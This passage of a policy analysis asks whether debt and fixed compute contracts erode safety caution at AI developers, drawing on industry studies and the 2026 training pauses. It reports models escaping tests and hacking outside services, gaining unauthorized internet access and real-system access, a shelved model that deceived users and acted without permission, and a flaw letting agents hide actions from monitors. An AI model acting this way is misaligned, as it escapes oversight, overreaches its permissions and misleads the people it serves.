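Nuclear power is an important counterexample because safety held up when financial incentives became stronger. After US states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. The new owners could keep more of any savings, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved.

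One explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down after a fault, so an owner who sells electricity at market prices has a strong reason to prevent faults. The US nuclear regulator also keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to close, so owners had limited freedom to save money by taking risks.

The study counts against the broad claim that financial pressure makes every dangerous industry less safe. It doesn't show that debt is harmless, because the sales changed owners' incentives to earn profits as well as how much they owed. It also had to rely on faults and other events much less serious than a meltdown.

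### How far the results apply to AI

There is fairly strong evidence that a lack of money can reduce safety, but weaker evidence that debt does. Rose measured profit, and Cohn and Wardlaw's best tests measured cash. Debt matters in those tests mainly because it leaves a company with less cash or less ability to borrow. A developer that borrows $10 billion and keeps it in the bank has more debt but can still pay for a delay. The results apply better to a developer that has spent the money on computing and started making payments.

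If AI developers responded as strongly as the companies in these studies, the average effect would be modest. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $100 billion of harm, and a severe cash shortage raises that chance by a tenth, to 2.2%. The expected harm would rise by $200 million a year. Preventing that increase would justify substantial spending, but most of the risk would exist without the shortage.

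However, effects can be much larger at the weakest companies than an average suggests. Profit had little clear effect on accidents at large airlines, and Dionne and colleagues found an effect of debt only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. The closest match among AI companies would be a developer whose value had fallen below its debts.

Airlines and manufacturers also make many small safety decisions. A manager puts off replacing a worn part, or a supervisor shortens a training course, and injuries rise by a few percent across thousands of workplaces. Releasing a powerful AI model is a single decision made by a few executives, often under public scrutiny. They may take more care over it than a factory manager takes over a routine repair, but one bad decision could do far more damage, and their choice can't be predicted from average injury rates in factories.

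Differences in regulation also complicate the comparison. The FAA sets minimum standards that an airline must meet regardless of its finances, yet Rose still found a link between profit and accidents. US AI developers have no comparable regulator that inspects their models and must approve them before release, so financial pressure could affect safety more than it did at airlines. The effect could also be smaller if customers and the public are watching a few famous developers more closely than they watched small airlines.

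Liability protects factory workers better than it would protect the victims of a large AI accident. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the employer about $99,000, including higher wages for dangerous work and work stoppages. They call the figure rough, but it suggests that employers bear a substantial part of the cost of injuries. Even so, injuries rose when employers were short of cash, and an AI developer that couldn't pay for the damage it caused would have even less reason to be careful.

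The biggest difference between these studies and AI is that the AI accidents that matter most would be larger and rarer. The average airline in Rose's study had a fatal accident about once every six years, so she relied mainly on a count that included nonfatal accidents. Her estimate for fatal accidents alone was larger but less precise. The closest evidence on deaths comes from Chinese coal mining. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study by Nie and Zhao, which found that coal companies with more debt had more workplace fatalities. The AI accidents that researchers worry about most would be far larger than a mine disaster, and none has happened often enough to study statistically.

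A record of minor incidents can be a poor guide to the risk of a major one, because different precautions prevent them. The metals company Alcoa limited forklifts to four miles an hour on one factory floor to prevent collisions. A rule like that can reduce injuries without making an explosion less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and US investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. An AI developer under financial pressure could likewise keep running the routine tests that catch common faults but cut short its search for rare and dangerous abilities, and its record of minor incidents might not get any worse.

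## What the AI developers' pauses of 2026 show

AI developers halted training or held back models for safety reasons several times in 2026, even though they owed their suppliers large fixed sums. These pauses are more direct evidence of how financial pressure affects caution than airline accidents or factory injuries are. But most lasted only days or weeks, and there is no sign that any put a payment at risk.

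### What stopped and what continued

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to training environments for about a month, and most new product features | Existing products | Later features, and the time of about 150 engineers |
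| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and the largest planned run until August 28 | Smaller training runs and tests | A later release of GPT-6 Astra, and extra monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Lower-risk training | A delay to unreleased models |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Customers' use of released models | 11 days of research |
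| OpenAI, September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later GPT-6 models | Sales of the shelved model |
| Meta, by September | The launch of a Muse model | Not reported | Later sales |

OpenAI's August pause came after its models broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". By September 1 it had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

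OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7. OpenAI launched Astra less than four weeks later, on September 3.

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, but it gave no amount. Part of the cost will continue, because monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. If a developer spends $500 million a month on computing that needs such monitoring, leaving it all idle for two weeks would waste about $230 million. The monitoring would add $100 million every month, so within three months it would have cost more than the pause.

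OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

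It is hard to judge whether 11 days was enough. On October 22 the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

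Of the six pauses, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best test of whether financing leaves room for caution, because releasing a nearly finished model is the quickest way for a developer to raise cash. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The timing was commercially awkward because Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke and OpenAI's developer conference was the next day.

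OpenAI kept part of its investment in GPT-6.1 Astra, since it plans to train the underlying system further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. In late October Willison (2026) was already writing about GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model in the same series. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra. The shelving therefore cost OpenAI only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. It may also have saved money, since businesses are unlikely to keep paying for a model that misreports its own work.

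Anthropic paused some AI training in August after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

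In the spring, Anthropic had made a less noticed but possibly more expensive decision to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stop developing most new features on its product teams. Axios describes these moves alongside the August pause, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates them to April, before the incidents. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. During a separate freeze of about a month, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it used for reinforcement learning and repaired those environments before using them again.

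Mark Zuckerberg attributed Meta's delay to safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. The delay is weak evidence of how debt affects caution, because Meta's advertising business could easily cover the cost of releasing a model late.

### Revenue, payments and share prices

Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter, when its product teams had stopped most new features, and 45% in the third, when it paused some training. The training pause probably had little to do with the slowdown, because it delays future models and any lost sales would come later. thezvi attributes the slowdown to weaker models, customers' concerns about data retention and perhaps the season.

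Anthropic's payments were not at risk either. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $131 billion in savings. OpenAI's position is less clear because it doesn't publish quarterly accounts. But thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which suggests that the August pause didn't harm OpenAI's business much.

Neither developer had listed its shares, so the stock market's reaction can be measured only through their suppliers' shares. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Oracle's shares rose more than 8%, AMD's 4.5% and Nvidia's almost 3%, according to iProUP's *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI sacudió Wall Street*. AMD's rise would have made the 160 million AMD shares that OpenAI can earn worth about $3.3 billion more. The article also mentions company results, interest rates and US employment figures, so the launch explains only part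 of these gains. Broadcom's shares fell 3.2%, mainly because of its own results.

The market's response to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was also hard to detect. The Nasdaq index fell 0.9% that day, but Heizereder (2026), in *OpenAI streicht KI-Modell nach gescheiterten Sicherheitstests*, cites an Associated Press report that linked the fall in US shares to a dispute with Iran and higher oil prices. A larger fall at one supplier might not show in such a broad index.

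Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* links the fall to slower growth and competition on price. Investors also worried about safety, and delays were only one of their concerns. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said misbehaving AI agents could lead to slower releases, lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust. An investor who worries about all of these may prefer a short delay to an accident.

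In their posts about the pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no objections from lenders or suppliers, but such complaints are usually private.

### What the pauses rule out

These pauses count against the strongest form of the argument, that a developer with heavy fixed obligations can't afford costly caution. Anthropic completed a $110 billion computing contract with Amazon in April, the same month it began moving engineers to security work. OpenAI shelved a major model while it owed Oracle and others for years of computing.

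The pauses of 2026 show much less about whether developers could afford a long pause. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently raised huge sums, stopped only part of their work, and could easily find other uses for spare chips. Most of the computing they had ordered had not arrived, so most of the bills had not come due. Being able to afford an 11-day pause in 2026 therefore doesn't mean a developer could afford a year-long one in 2029.

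A long pause would be different because a developer's revenue can depend heavily on new models. In the most recent quarter Anthropic reported, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Suppose a developer with the same pattern earns $60 billion a year and releases nothing new for a year. If half of the revenue that normally comes from new models went to rivals, it would lose $24 billion. The loss could be far smaller, since many customers might stay with an older model that worked well, but no developer has tried a pause that long.

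The public record is also one-sided. A developer that pauses usually announces it and may gain some credit for doing so. If executives decided against a pause because of the cost, they would have no reason to tell anyone.

### What executives have told investors

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company has to order computing long before it knows what its revenue will be. If it bought enough to serve a business with $1 trillion of yearly revenue and the growth came a year late, he said, it could go bankrupt. Amodei was explaining why Anthropic doesn't buy even more computing, not discussing safety, but a pause that delayed growth by a year would leave the company with the same unpaid bills.

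In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that less careful rivals might improve their models faster than it can, according to Yeni Şafak.

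Together, these warnings make up most of the argument that fixed payments discourage caution. Safety work can slow new models, new models bring in most of the revenue, and Anthropic needs growing revenue to pay its bills. But Anthropic didn't tell investors that it would reduce safety work to avoid a default. Companies preparing to list their shares also routinely disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The prospectus is therefore good evidence of how the pressure could arise, but it does little to show that the pressure has changed a decision.

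thezvi thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. If so, the pressure came from the shareholders it hoped to attract, who have no fixed payment to collect but do expect growth.

OpenAI may have let safety concerns affect its finances when it postponed its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signaled that the company wouldn't list while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports instead that OpenAI wants to see how investors receive Anthropic's listing first. Either way, OpenAI was confident enough of its funding to do without the money from a 2026 listing.

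### Pressure from debt and pressure from rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Its stated reason, which Axios quoted in August, was that rivals might carry on while one developer paused. This argument about competition would apply equally to a developer with no debts.

The original commitment was also weaker than many people believed. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy required a pause only "implicitly", and Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. A critic of the policy said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", the same image Myers used for loan covenants.

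Anthropic dropped the commitment in February, before it signed some of its largest contracts. It completed the Amazon agreement in April and several agreements with SpaceX between May and October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It may already have been planning these agreements in February, so the timing doesn't completely rule out financial motives.

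An industry-wide pause would help separate competitive pressure from financial pressure. If every developer stopped at once, none would lose customers to a rival with a newer model, but all would still owe their suppliers. They might also find it harder to rent out spare chips, because other developers would have spare chips too. In its August post, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down on its own.

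Anthropic's support for a coordinated slowdown makes more sense if it is worried mainly about rivals rather than its bills. This isn't conclusive, since a company gives up nothing by supporting such a slowdown until one happens. OpenAI's August pause shows why developers want coordination. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up in the same week that OpenAI announced it had slowed down.

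Debt and competition also make each other worse. A developer with no fixed obligations can lose a tenth of its customers to a rival and carry on as a smaller business. A developer that owes most of its revenue to suppliers might be unable to pay them after the same loss.

### Contract terms that decide the cost of a pause

A developer's contracts determine how much of its computing bill it can avoid during a pause. The table shows how common terms would probably work, though a particular contract's wording could change the result.

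| Term | Pause of a few weeks | Pause of a year | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to end the contract | Saves nothing if the notice period is longer than the pause | Stops payments once the notice period ends | The developer may not get the capacity back |
| Force majeure | Little help | Little help | The developer chose to pause |
| Halt ordered by a regulator or court | Depends on the wording | May suspend or end some duties | The order may leave other uses of the chips open |
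| Right to resell capacity | Little time to find a buyer | Could recover much of the cost | Prices may fall, especially if other developers pause too |

Anthropic's SpaceX agreements show the value and limits of a right to leave. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, which it expected in December 2026. If the 90-day notice period in its first agreement applies to all of them, Anthropic would then pay about $9.3 billion between giving notice and leaving. None of the 2026 training pauses clearly lasted 90 days, so giving notice would have saved Anthropic little or nothing. SpaceX can also end the first agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital, so Anthropic could lose the computing capacity while it still needs it.

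A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a company's duties when something outside its control gets in the way. Oracle used one in September 2026, when it sent a notice over energy delays to the developer of Project Jupiter, a data center planned for New Mexico (Wheatley, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, September 24, 2026). Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the delays affected the planned opening in 2028. It said it wasn't leaving the project, according to the Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

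Oracle could make that claim because it was waiting for a building that might not be ready. An AI developer that chose to pause training would have a much weaker case, since its chips would still work. Many force majeure clauses also don't excuse missed payments.

A government order might give the developer a better case. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. But even if the court agreed, OpenAI could still use its computing capacity for research and existing products, and its suppliers could argue that it owed them the full amount.

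If a contract excuses payments after a government order, the developer would save more by being ordered to stop than by stopping voluntarily, so it would have a financial reason to wait for an order even when it already thought a pause was wise. None of the contract terms described here lets a developer stop paying because it has found a safety problem, but most of the full contracts are private, and some may contain such a clause.

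### Ways to protect room for caution

A pause clause would let a developer suspend its minimum payments for a limited time after a serious safety finding and make them up at the end of the contract. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $1 billion a month for five years and soon afterward pauses for three months. The supplier receives $3 billion about five years late, which costs it roughly $960 million at an interest rate of 8%. If there is a 10% chance of this happening, the clause should cost the developer about $100 million, or less than 0.2% of the contract.

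The true price would probably be higher. The supplier has to pay its own landlord and lenders during the three months, and a supplier like CoreWeave may need its lenders' consent to change a contract. A developer with too few customers might also claim a safety problem to escape its bills. The supplier could reduce that risk by requiring an independent evaluator to confirm the problem.

Cancelable capacity doesn't require anyone to judge whether a pause is justified, but it costs more. At CoreWeave's prices, 1,000 megawatts would cost $20 billion to $25 billion a year on long contracts. Moving a fifth of it to short contracts would add $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or 12% to 20%. During a pause, the developer would still owe the full amount for the other four-fifths.

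A cash reserve is cheaper for a developer that can borrow. If the developer borrowed $10 billion at 8.5% and earned 5% on the money, the reserve would cost a net $350 million a year. The reserve would cover the developer's bills during a pause, but it might not satisfy a loan covenant that counts only new revenue. Executives could also spend the reserve on chips unless they had promised lenders or shareholders to keep it for safety.

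Disclosure would be the least expensive measure. A developer could publish its cash, the payments it can't cancel over the next two years, its notice periods and any covenants that a delay might break. Outsiders could then estimate how many months the developer could afford to pause, instead of working from totals that mix firm contracts with plans. Developers have reasons to resist. Suppliers could charge more if they knew a developer couldn't leave, and rivals could time a price cut for when the developer was short of cash. Publishing the figures a few months late, or giving them only to a regulator, would reduce both problems.
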